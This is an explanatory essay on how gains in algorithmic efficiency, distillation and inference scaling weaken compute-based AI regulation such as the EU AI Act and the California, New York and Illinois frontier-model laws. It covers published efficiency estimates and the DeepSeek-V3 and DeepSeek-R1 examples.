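# How algorithmic efficiency and inference scaling erode compute-based AI governance

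## Why regulators count computing power

Compute-based AI governance regulates artificial intelligence through the computing power that developers use to build it. The European Union and several American states place special duties on a developer once the training of a model passes a set number of arithmetic operations, and the United States restricts which countries can buy the fastest AI chips. Both approaches use computing power as a proxy for what an AI system can do and how much harm it could cause, which regulators care about more but can measure less well. This proxy has become less reliable as better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations. Developers also train new models on the outputs of older ones, and a finished model often does better if it runs for longer on each task.

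### Operations, training and inference

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, which a computer multiplies and adds to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Regulators use "compute" to mean the total number of these operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes this total from a chip's speed, which engineers state in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

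Developers use compute in two phases, training and inference. During training, they adjust the model's parameters to improve its predictions on data. Most of this computation has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Shorter stages follow, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Inference means running the finished model for users. Training happens in one place over weeks or months, while inference happens whenever someone sends a request, on whatever machines hold a copy of the model.

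Two rules of thumb give the size of each:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × generated tokens

The 2 reflects the roughly one multiplication and one addition that each parameter takes part in for every token. Training uses this forward pass plus a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and takes about twice as much computation, bringing the total to 6. Many recent models route each token through only some of their parameters, and for these models both formulas should count only the active parameters. Both formulas leave out some smaller amounts of computation, such as the extra work of relating tokens to one another in very long texts.

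Take a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters, all of them active, and a training set of 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A developer can also calculate the total from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieve. If A100s achieve 40 per cent of their rated speed (an assumption, though not an unusual one), this run needs some 160,000 chip-weeks, or about 12,000 chips for three months. Newer chips are several times faster, so fewer would do, but the run would still need a data centre.

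Answering one request takes far less compute than training the model. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10³ = 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which is one thirty-billionth of the training run. Training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, so total inference compute overtakes training compute once the model has generated three times as many tokens as it trained on. This model would get there after 30 billion answers, which 100 million people asking ten questions a day would reach in a month. Over the life of a widely used system, according to the law journal article, inference can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. The thresholds now in law nonetheless apply to training compute.

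### The case for compute as a regulatory target

To monitor the most dangerous models, regulators first have to identify them, preferably before anyone can use them. Most of the obvious measures aren't available that early. Capability tests can't be run until a model has been trained, and the number of users is unknown until release. Training compute can be estimated earlier, because a developer has to choose the sizes of the model and data set, and reserve the chips, before training begins. The estimate above needed only two numbers, both of which the developer sets when planning the run.

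Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate and that outsiders can check it. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows roughly how much computation they performed, and it can confirm a developer's figure without seeing the model's design or data. Compute also tracks cost, so a high enough threshold exempts universities and small firms, which could not afford to reach it, and puts the paperwork on companies that can bear it.

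The physical side of compute also matters to regulators. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names four properties that distinguish compute from data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI: large computing facilities are detectable, suppliers can withhold chips from a buyer whereas a published idea is open to anyone, chips and their output are quantifiable, and the supply chain is highly concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which TSMC needs. There are also few buyers at the top end. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a legal briefing from the summer of 2026, put the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP at a handful, but cited a projection of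 about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator can know each of a handful of models well, but will find that harder with 200.

Compute is useful to regulators largely because it is related to capability. The evidence for this comes mainly from scaling laws, which are empirical relationships between training compute and a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. As developers increase compute, along with parameters and data, loss falls along a fairly smooth curve. Developers acted on this finding, and the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to the law journal article.

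Regulators, though, worry about practical abilities rather than loss, and these improve less smoothly with compute. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication before performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers hold that such jumps result from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. But according to the article, all-or-nothing outcomes are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Either way, models trained with much more compute have tended to be more capable, which is enough for regulators to decide whom to examine. This tendency is too general to predict which dangerous ability will appear at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and no threshold figure was derived from such a prediction.

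Heim and Koessler accept this limit. They write that some models trained with a lot of compute may be harmless, and some trained with little may be dangerous. They therefore recommend using compute as an initial filter, so that crossing the threshold leads to notification and closer study, and the results of that study mostly decide which safeguards a developer has to adopt.

### The thresholds now in law

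The EU AI Act has the lowest of the statutory thresholds. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore counts as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines add a much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, 2025), a summary on a website about the law, gives both figures.

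In the United States, state laws set the compute thresholds. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, names California, New York and Illinois as the states with frontier-AI oversight laws. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), came first. Its definitions recur almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

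| Legal text | Training compute | Revenue test | Main consequences | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Commission guidelines | Above 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate language, images or video | None | General-purpose model: documentation, training-data summary, copyright policy | August 2025 |
| EU: AI Act, Article 51 | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Presumed systemic risk: notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | August 2025; full enforcement powers from August 2026 |
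| California: SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | All: transparency and incident reports. Above the revenue line: published safety framework and risk assessments | January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10²⁶ operations | Same | Largely the same, with faster incident reports | January 2027 |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Same | Largely the same, plus yearly independent audits above the revenue line | Disclosure statements from January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

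The California date comes from the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), and the New York date comes from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Illinois dates come from the engrossed bill, an earlier version than the one the governor signed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports the same compute and revenue figures for the enacted law.

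The revenue test in these acts only adds duties for a company that has already crossed the compute threshold. A firm with billions in revenue and a very capable model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train is not a "frontier developer" in any of the three states. New York's original act defined "large" developers by compute. The 2026 amendment defines them by revenue instead, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, but compute still determines which companies the act covers.

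The European threshold is a presumption, with exceptions in both directions. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can submit evidence that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The three state acts define a frontier model by computing power alone, without such exceptions. California does require a yearly review of its definition, and the Commission can amend the European figure. The hypothetical model of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall under the systemic-risk rules in Europe but below the American thresholds by a factor of about eight.

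Regulators must also choose which computation to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning is repetitive, often done by other companies, and small. As of 2024, it usually took around 1 per cent of pre-training compute, and about 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. The state laws include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so the count remains accurate if those later stages grow. The European guidelines also include the computation used to generate synthetic training data, even data the developer then discards, but exclude failed experiments and evaluation runs. Under the guidelines, estimates should be accurate to within 30 per cent. An error of that size could put the hypothetical model on either side of the European threshold, but it matters little over time, because training runs that grow fourfold a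 year grow by 30 per cent in about ten weeks.

The United States currently has no federal compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first one anywhere, at 10²⁶ operations, and required companies above it to notify the government and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. A later Trump order creates a voluntary scheme for frontier models that has no compute threshold and, according to Mondaq, leaves the director of the National Security Agency to determine which models it covers. The three states have in effect kept Biden's threshold.

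American export controls on advanced chips apply the same idea one step earlier. The reasoning is that a country that cannot buy enough fast chips cannot assemble the compute for a leading training run. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has defined the restricted chips by their technical performance, so the rules limit access to hardware rather than the total compute any one model uses.

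### The inference behind the rules

Thresholds and chip controls both depend on a short argument:

1. A highly capable AI system requires a large amount of training compute.
2. A large amount of training compute requires many advanced chips.
3. Rules on compute therefore reach the most capable systems.

The second premise is mostly arithmetic, as the 12,000 A100s suggest, though faster chips reduce the number needed. The disagreement is over the first. Heim and Koessler call compute hard to circumvent because a developer who uses less of it will generally end up with a weaker model, but only for a given architecture and training algorithm. They expect algorithms to improve gradually enough for regulators to adjust, whereas Sara Hooker, a critic they respond to, thinks thresholds may soon be obsolete. How fast algorithms improve is an empirical question, and much policy depends on the answer.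 The premise also assumes that a model's capability is settled by the time training ends, which is doubtful when the model can be run for longer at inference. It further assumes that the developer paid for all the compute that went into the model, which is doubtful when the model was trained on another company's model.

Even if the argument for compute thresholds is sound, it shows only that they cover the most capable systems. Regulators may want to cover every system capable of serious harm, and thresholds can miss some of these once firms below the threshold can afford to build models with last year's leading abilities. California's legislators anticipated this in the findings of SB 53, where they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

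## Algorithmic efficiency and the dispute over its speed

Compute thresholds work only as long as a highly capable model takes a lot of training compute. The amount falls every year, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency measures this: the less training compute a given capability takes, the higher the efficiency. If a capability takes C(0) operations at the start, and the amount falls by the same factor g every year, then after t years it takes

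C(t) = C(0) / gᵗ

The hypothetical model in the previous section took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 12,000 A100 chips running for three months. Published central estimates of g range from below 2 to about 60. The table shows what a developer would need to match the hypothetical model two years later.

| g | Compute needed after two years | A100s for three months | Time for the requirement to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
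| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,300 | 7.6 months |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 120 | 3.6 months |
| 60 | 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3 or 4 | 2 months |

At the low end, the job still needs a small data centre, which a regulator could find, but at the high end it fits in one machine. The formula also assumes that g is constant over time and the same for every developer, and there is evidence against both assumptions.

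### Where the savings come from

Some of the savings come from a model's architecture, the layout of its calculations. Until 2017, language models usually used the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes text one token at a time. Google researchers introduced the Transformer that year. It processes all the tokens in a passage in parallel during training, and nearly every large language model now uses it. Mixture-of-experts models reduce computation further by sending each token through only part of the network.

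Other savings come from the training recipe, which includes the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters), the schedule that sets how large each adjustment is, and the split of compute between a bigger model and more data. Models also learn faster from carefully filtered and mixed text. Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training, can add abilities using a small share of the total compute.

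Researchers compare such different improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to deliver the same benefit. If a new recipe needs 10²³ FLOP to match the performance the old one reached with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, its gain is 3.

The word "algorithmic" may misdescribe the source of most of the gain. Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that forecasters apply the label to all progress that compute doesn't explain, and that most of this progress comes from better data. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, largely agrees. He prefers the term "software progress" in the institute's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

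Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. They trained small models from scratch on combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, chosen to represent the state of the art in the years from 2019 to 2025. Each run used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

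The joint improvement was only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years, compared with the factor of 44 one might expect from the two together. This is the lowest of the recent estimates, and Patel and Han give good reasons for this. Their runs were too small to benefit from changes that help large models, and they left out post-training, synthetic data and better tokenizers (the software that cuts text into tokens). The share they assign to data may not carry over to large models either, because a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts, while a small one has little capacity to waste on bad text.

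### Measuring the rate

The earliest well-known measurement of algorithmic efficiency comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which tracked the least compute that later models needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a famous image classifier from 2012. By 2019, that amount had fallen by a factor of 44, or about 1.7x a year.

Most of the researchers Hernandez and Brown spoke to found 44x surprisingly high. Hernandez and Brown thought it might be a large underestimate, because it counts only the progress made after a capability is first reached. It leaves out the work that made AlexNet possible, although reaching the same accuracy with much older methods might have taken an astronomical amount of compute. A later study of computer vision by Erdil and Besiroglu put the rate at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5x, with an 80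 per cent interval from 1.8x to 6x. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* uses that study as an input.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the standard reference for language. It fits a statistical model to results from hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, relating each one's prediction error to its parameters, training data and date. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is the source of the widely quoted figure of 3x a year. With updated data, the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5x to 64x. The study covers pre-training only, and its data stop before developers began training models to reason at length.

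Ho describes a further weakness of the estimate in the Epoch AI essay. His model assumed that efficiency depends only on the date, so that every laboratory uses equally good methods in any given year. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, pointed out that if the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the model can't cleanly separate the effects of compute and methods. Correcting for this could raise or lower the estimate substantially, and might make the growth rate as much as nine times lower.

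Newer studies use benchmark scores instead of prediction error, which lets them capture some of the gains from post-training. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and four colleagues placed models on a common capability scale and assumed a simple relationship:

capability = k × log₁₀(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of ten times more compute, and b is the quality of a developer's methods and data. If b rises by an amount Δb in a year, a developer can reach the old capability with less compute by a factor of

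g = 10^(Δb / k)

The main estimate was about 6x a year. Because k is in the exponent, a modest error in it changes the result a lot. If the true k were half the estimated value, 6x would become 36x. Epoch AI gives a 95 per cent interval of 2x to 50x, depending on which family of models is used to estimate k. An alternative statistical method gave 20x, and simply tracking the cheapest models over time gave a central estimate of 10x.

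The highest figures come from this simpler method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is a post by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours strict international limits on AI development. Scher took capability scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks, and training compute from Epoch AI's database. For each of several score levels, he found the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models gives a value of g for that level.

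Across models released between March 2023 and September 2025, the median slope was 16x a year. A weighted average, using weights Scher chose by judgement, was 57x, which he rounds to 60x. His overall estimate is lower than this headline figure, at about 20x, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 200x.

The individual slopes vary enormously. In the full version of the post, the slope was 8.6x a year at a score level of 20, 210x at 25, and about 30,000x at 45. The slope at 45 began with Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same range and, on Epoch AI's estimate, used far less. The difference arose because xAI had been less efficient than Anthropic, not because algorithms had improved by an order of magnitude in a week.

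Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, suspected that a few wasteful models like this accounted for the whole result. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The average fell from 57x to 44x, but the median stayed at 16x, and Shah withdrew that objection. The median is therefore the better guide, though using it doesn't fix other problems with the data.

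Scher also compared two models from the same company, Alibaba, which removes some of the differences between laboratories. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which implies an efficiency gain of at least 40x per year. However, the newer model generates many more tokens per answer and costs more to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

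Ho's February 2026 essay is the most recent attempt to weigh all this evidence. He counts all training compute, including post-training, and his best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows 10x a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 50x. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his estimate might change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | Capability held constant | Yearly factor g | Interval |
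|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7 | Not stated |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Prediction error of language models | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmark scale | 6 | 2 to 50 (95%) |
| MIRI | Average of ten benchmarks | 16 (median) to 57 (weighted mean) | 2 to 200 (80%), around an overall view of 20 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | Capability in general | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |
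| Patel and Han | Ten easy benchmarks, small models | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 (one standard deviation) |

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Some of the most valuable improvements barely change a model's prediction error on ordinary text. A model that has learned to follow instructions or check its own work may do far better on a mathematics test without getting any better at predicting the next word of a web page. Estimates based on benchmarks include these gains, so they are higher. Ho's essay cites an estimate that, on some science and mathematics tests, the first reasoning models improved performance as much as using about ten times the training compute would have. An improvement like this happens once, so a study whose period includes it will show a faster yearly rate than one whose period doesn't.

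Benchmarks can also make later models look more efficient than they are, because developers can train specifically for the tests that matter for publicity and test questions leak into training data over time. Shah raised both points against Scher's figures. He added that training compute used to be a fair measure of the resources a capability required, but that models that reason at length shift part of that requirement to inference. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning setting, so his method attributes the whole improvement to training. Scher defends this on the grounds that running a model on a dangerous task usually costs little, so what matters is whether it can do the task at all.

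Researchers also measure two different things under the same name. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. Frontier progress is the amount by which better methods raise the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because it requires only release dates, scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing what last year's methods would have achieved with this year's compute. No company spends hundreds of millions of dollars to test this, so researchers extrapolate from smaller runs.

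Scher leaves open whether algorithmic progress is faster at the frontier or in catching up to it. At the frontier, extra compute may bring ever smaller improvements, which would make better methods especially valuable there. Followers, however, know that the goal is possible and may know roughly how the leader reached it. They can also use the leading model to produce training data, or train directly on its outputs, which is called distillation. Ho and his colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main 2025 estimate, because the compute behind the older model doesn't appear in the newer one's total. Scher included them, reasoning that existing models will by default help train future ones, so an estimate of how soon others can catch up should count that help.

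Each choice is right for its own question. For a compute threshold, the question is mostly Scher's, which is how soon a developer below the threshold can build what only developers above it could build before. The relevant rate is catch-up progress, including distillation as long as leading models remain available to copy from. Shah thinks Scher's method overstates catch-up progress but still considers 3x too low an estimate of it. Their forecasts were closer than their argument suggested. Scher forecast that one specific requirement would fall twentyfold between September 2025 and September 2026, and Shah's forecast for the same quantity worked out at about thirteenfold.

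The agreement among the lower estimates is weaker support for 3x than it appears, because they don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known estimates of 3x to 4x a year, with halving times between six and eight months. One is from the 2024 language-model study, and another is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The third is based on the falling price of running open models, corrected for cheaper hardware, so it concerns inference rather than training.

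Many leading developers don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Scher's method is especially sensitive to mistakes in these estimates because it always selects the model with the lowest one. Early versions of his analysis gave about 200x a year, until he found errors in the compute estimates for a couple of small models. The main 2025 estimate by Ho and his colleagues avoids this problem, but its value of k comes from only twelve models, all from Meta's Llama series.

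A range of roughly 5x to 20x a year for catch-up progress seems reasonable on this evidence, though values well outside it remain possible. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, quotes the full range from 3x to 60x. Even the low end is fast for a rule meant to last several years.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All the estimates so far assume that everyone's compute goes g times further each year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the historical gain came from scale rather than the passage of time. The 2024 language-model study implies a total gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023, and they tried to find the inventions responsible.

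The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove one improvement at a time to measure its contribution. In a small Transformer, they replaced the activation function, the method of encoding word order, the normalization (which keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range), the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer. Each time, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed prediction error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

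The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from an LSTM to a Transformer, predicts 21.7x, but a model with all the improvements gained only 7.9x over the LSTM. Patel and Han's figures show a similar shortfall. Adding generous estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenizers brought the total to about 76x, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

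The team then trained models of increasing size, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each type:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets how quickly the remaining error shrinks as compute C grows. It was 0.093 for a modern Transformer, almost the same (0.089) for a Transformer without the post-2017 refinements, and 0.067 for the LSTM.

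Because the two curves have different exponents, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM depends on the amount of compute. Setting the curves equal shows that the advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, it was 7.9x at a high level of error and 29x at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. By contrast, the refinements since 2017 shift the curve by roughly the same factor at every size.

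Gundlach and colleagues identify one other improvement that depends on scale, a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 an influential paper by Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that they should increase model size and training data at about the same rate. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute on small models but more and more as models grew.

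Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget of a typical notable model in 2023, the gains multiply as follows:

352 (LSTM to early Transformer) × 3.7 (better split of compute) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360x total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. Over eleven years, the total is equivalent to about 2.1x a year. The 22,000x figure is 6.5 times as large as the team's total, and they suggest better data, improved tokenizers and many small inventions as possible reasons for the gap.

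Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar pattern from separate work at the University of Chicago. In a model of 165 million parameters, three improvements that help models of any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5x. He estimates that the Transformer gives a gain of 10x to 50x in large models.

The exact total of 3,360x is unreliable because the LSTM runs used less than about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers some five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would range from 485x to 35,860x. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as Transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes account for the largest part of the gain is much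 more reliable than the exact total, because it held in every variant tested.

This result means that algorithms have helped small developers less than the usual figures imply. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress over the whole period may have been only about 20x, less than the 32x that faster chips would bring over a decade of Moore's law. Frontier companies, which kept increasing their budgets, saw gains of thousands or tens of thousands of times.

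Regulators should not take too much comfort from this. A company that trains with 10²⁴ FLOP uses only a hundredth of the compute needed to reach a 10²⁶ threshold, but nearly 80 times the 2023 figure used in the extrapolation, so it gets the full benefit of the Transformer. The developers who miss out are students and hobbyists, who were never likely to build a dangerous model from scratch.

The switch from LSTMs also cannot explain the rapid catch-up since 2023, because nearly all the language models in Scher's comparisons used Transformers, and the later ones reached the same scores with less compute. Better data, distillation and post-training are more likely causes. Ho similarly notes in his essay that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

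Scale-dependence matters more for forecasts. The measured rate of progress depends on the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same methods, so nothing new is invented along the way. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs still grows by about 63 per cent a year, because their advantage widens with size, while their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays at 2x.

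A long record of fast progress against an old method therefore does not guarantee progress from today's methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats this as weak evidence that past rates are a poor guide to future ones, which seems about right. If large training runs are needed to find and exploit the best ideas, limits on compute would also slow the growth of efficiency, g, and export controls would have a larger effect than the simple formula suggests.

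### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

The best-known example of efficiency overcoming a shortage of chips is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to Josephson, its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Meta had used 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China after the first export controls, with slower connections between chips but about the same arithmetic speed.

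The ratio is 11 to 1. To turn the hours into operations, assume that each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40 per cent of that, the same share as in the earlier A100 example:

- Llama 3.1 405B: 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- DeepSeek-V3: 2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

These are rough figures. DeepSeek did some of its arithmetic at lower precision, which chips perform faster, so an hour of its chip time may not represent the same amount of computation as an hour of Meta's. The result for DeepSeek is still close to the 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for a later model in the same series.

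Josephson attributes DeepSeek's performance to a mixture-of-experts design, lower-precision arithmetic and a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism a Transformer uses to relate tokens to one another. He adds that the most important of these work best in large models, so DeepSeek still needed a substantial cluster to benefit from them.

An elevenfold saving in five months would be more than 300x a year, far above even Scher's headline figure, but the comparison can't support such a rate, mainly because Llama 3.1 405B is a poor baseline. Meta chose a conventional design that uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V3 has a mixture-of-experts design that uses only a fraction of its 671 billion at a time. Mixture-of-experts designs already existed when Meta trained Llama, so part of the saving reflects Meta's choice of design rather than anything researchers discovered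 in those five months. Shah also says the Llama model is widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute.

The hours also cover only the final runs. They omit each company's failed attempts and smaller experiments, as well as any compute that went into producing training data or into other models whose outputs DeepSeek may have used. A competitor starting from nothing would therefore need more than 2.788 million hours to repeat the achievement, though access to DeepSeek's published methods would reduce the number of experiments needed.

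However, Meta's reasons for choosing an inefficient design make no difference under a rule based on training compute. The European count excludes failed experiments anyway. On these estimates, Llama 3.1 405B was trained with more than four times the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3 with less than half of it.

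## Distillation and the reuse of existing models

DeepSeek-V3's total of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP covers only its own final training run. A model can also benefit from computation that another company paid for earlier, and distillation is the clearest case. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger or stronger. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with a small fraction of the compute, and a threshold based only on the student's own training leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

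### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position in a text, and the software then picks one token. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 6 per cent and Melbourne 2 per cent, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. A developer can train the student on these probabilities, known as soft labels, or on the text the teacher produces.

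With soft labels, the student processes the same text as the teacher, and training brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's by minimizing

loss = − Σ p_teacher(token) × log p_student(token)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The student learns from a single sentence that Canberra is right and also that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Paris. The developer needs the teacher's full list of probabilities, which usually means having a copy of the teacher, and the method works most easily when both models divide text into the same tokens.

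Training on written answers requires much less access, since any customer of an online AI service can collect them. The developer sends the teacher many questions and fine-tunes the student on the answers as if people had written them. The loss at each position is now just −log p_student(chosen token). Averaged over enough answers, this pushes the student in the same direction as soft labels, but each answer carries less information. Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters built by a team of six, was trained on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) puts Orca's training compute at a tenth of ChatGPT's.

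The student model saves compute partly because it is smaller and partly because finding a good answer takes more compute than learning from one. The second difference can be large. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero taught itself by searching through possible continuations before each move and then training on the result. The search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move and the training about 10¹¹, according to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A language model that learns to reason by reinforcement learning also has to generate many attempts, including failed ones, whereas a student can learn from the teacher's finished solutions.

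### The DeepSeek-R1 experiment

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model which it made by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of DeepSeek-V3. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also compares two ways of teaching a smaller model to reason, both starting from Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba.

DeepSeek trained one copy directly by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the model made over five million attempts. DeepSeek fine-tuned the other copy without reinforcement learning, going through 800,000 examples generated with R1 two or three times.

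| Test (per cent correct) | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test. DeepSeek concludes that small models relying on reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still not match distilled ones. The scores support the claim about performance better than the claim about computing power, because the paper doesn't report the compute used for either run. If the attempts and the R1 examples were about equally long, the formulas for training and inference imply that reinforcement learning took only about three to five times as many operations as distillation.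 The distilled model's much higher scores are more impressive than this saving in compute.

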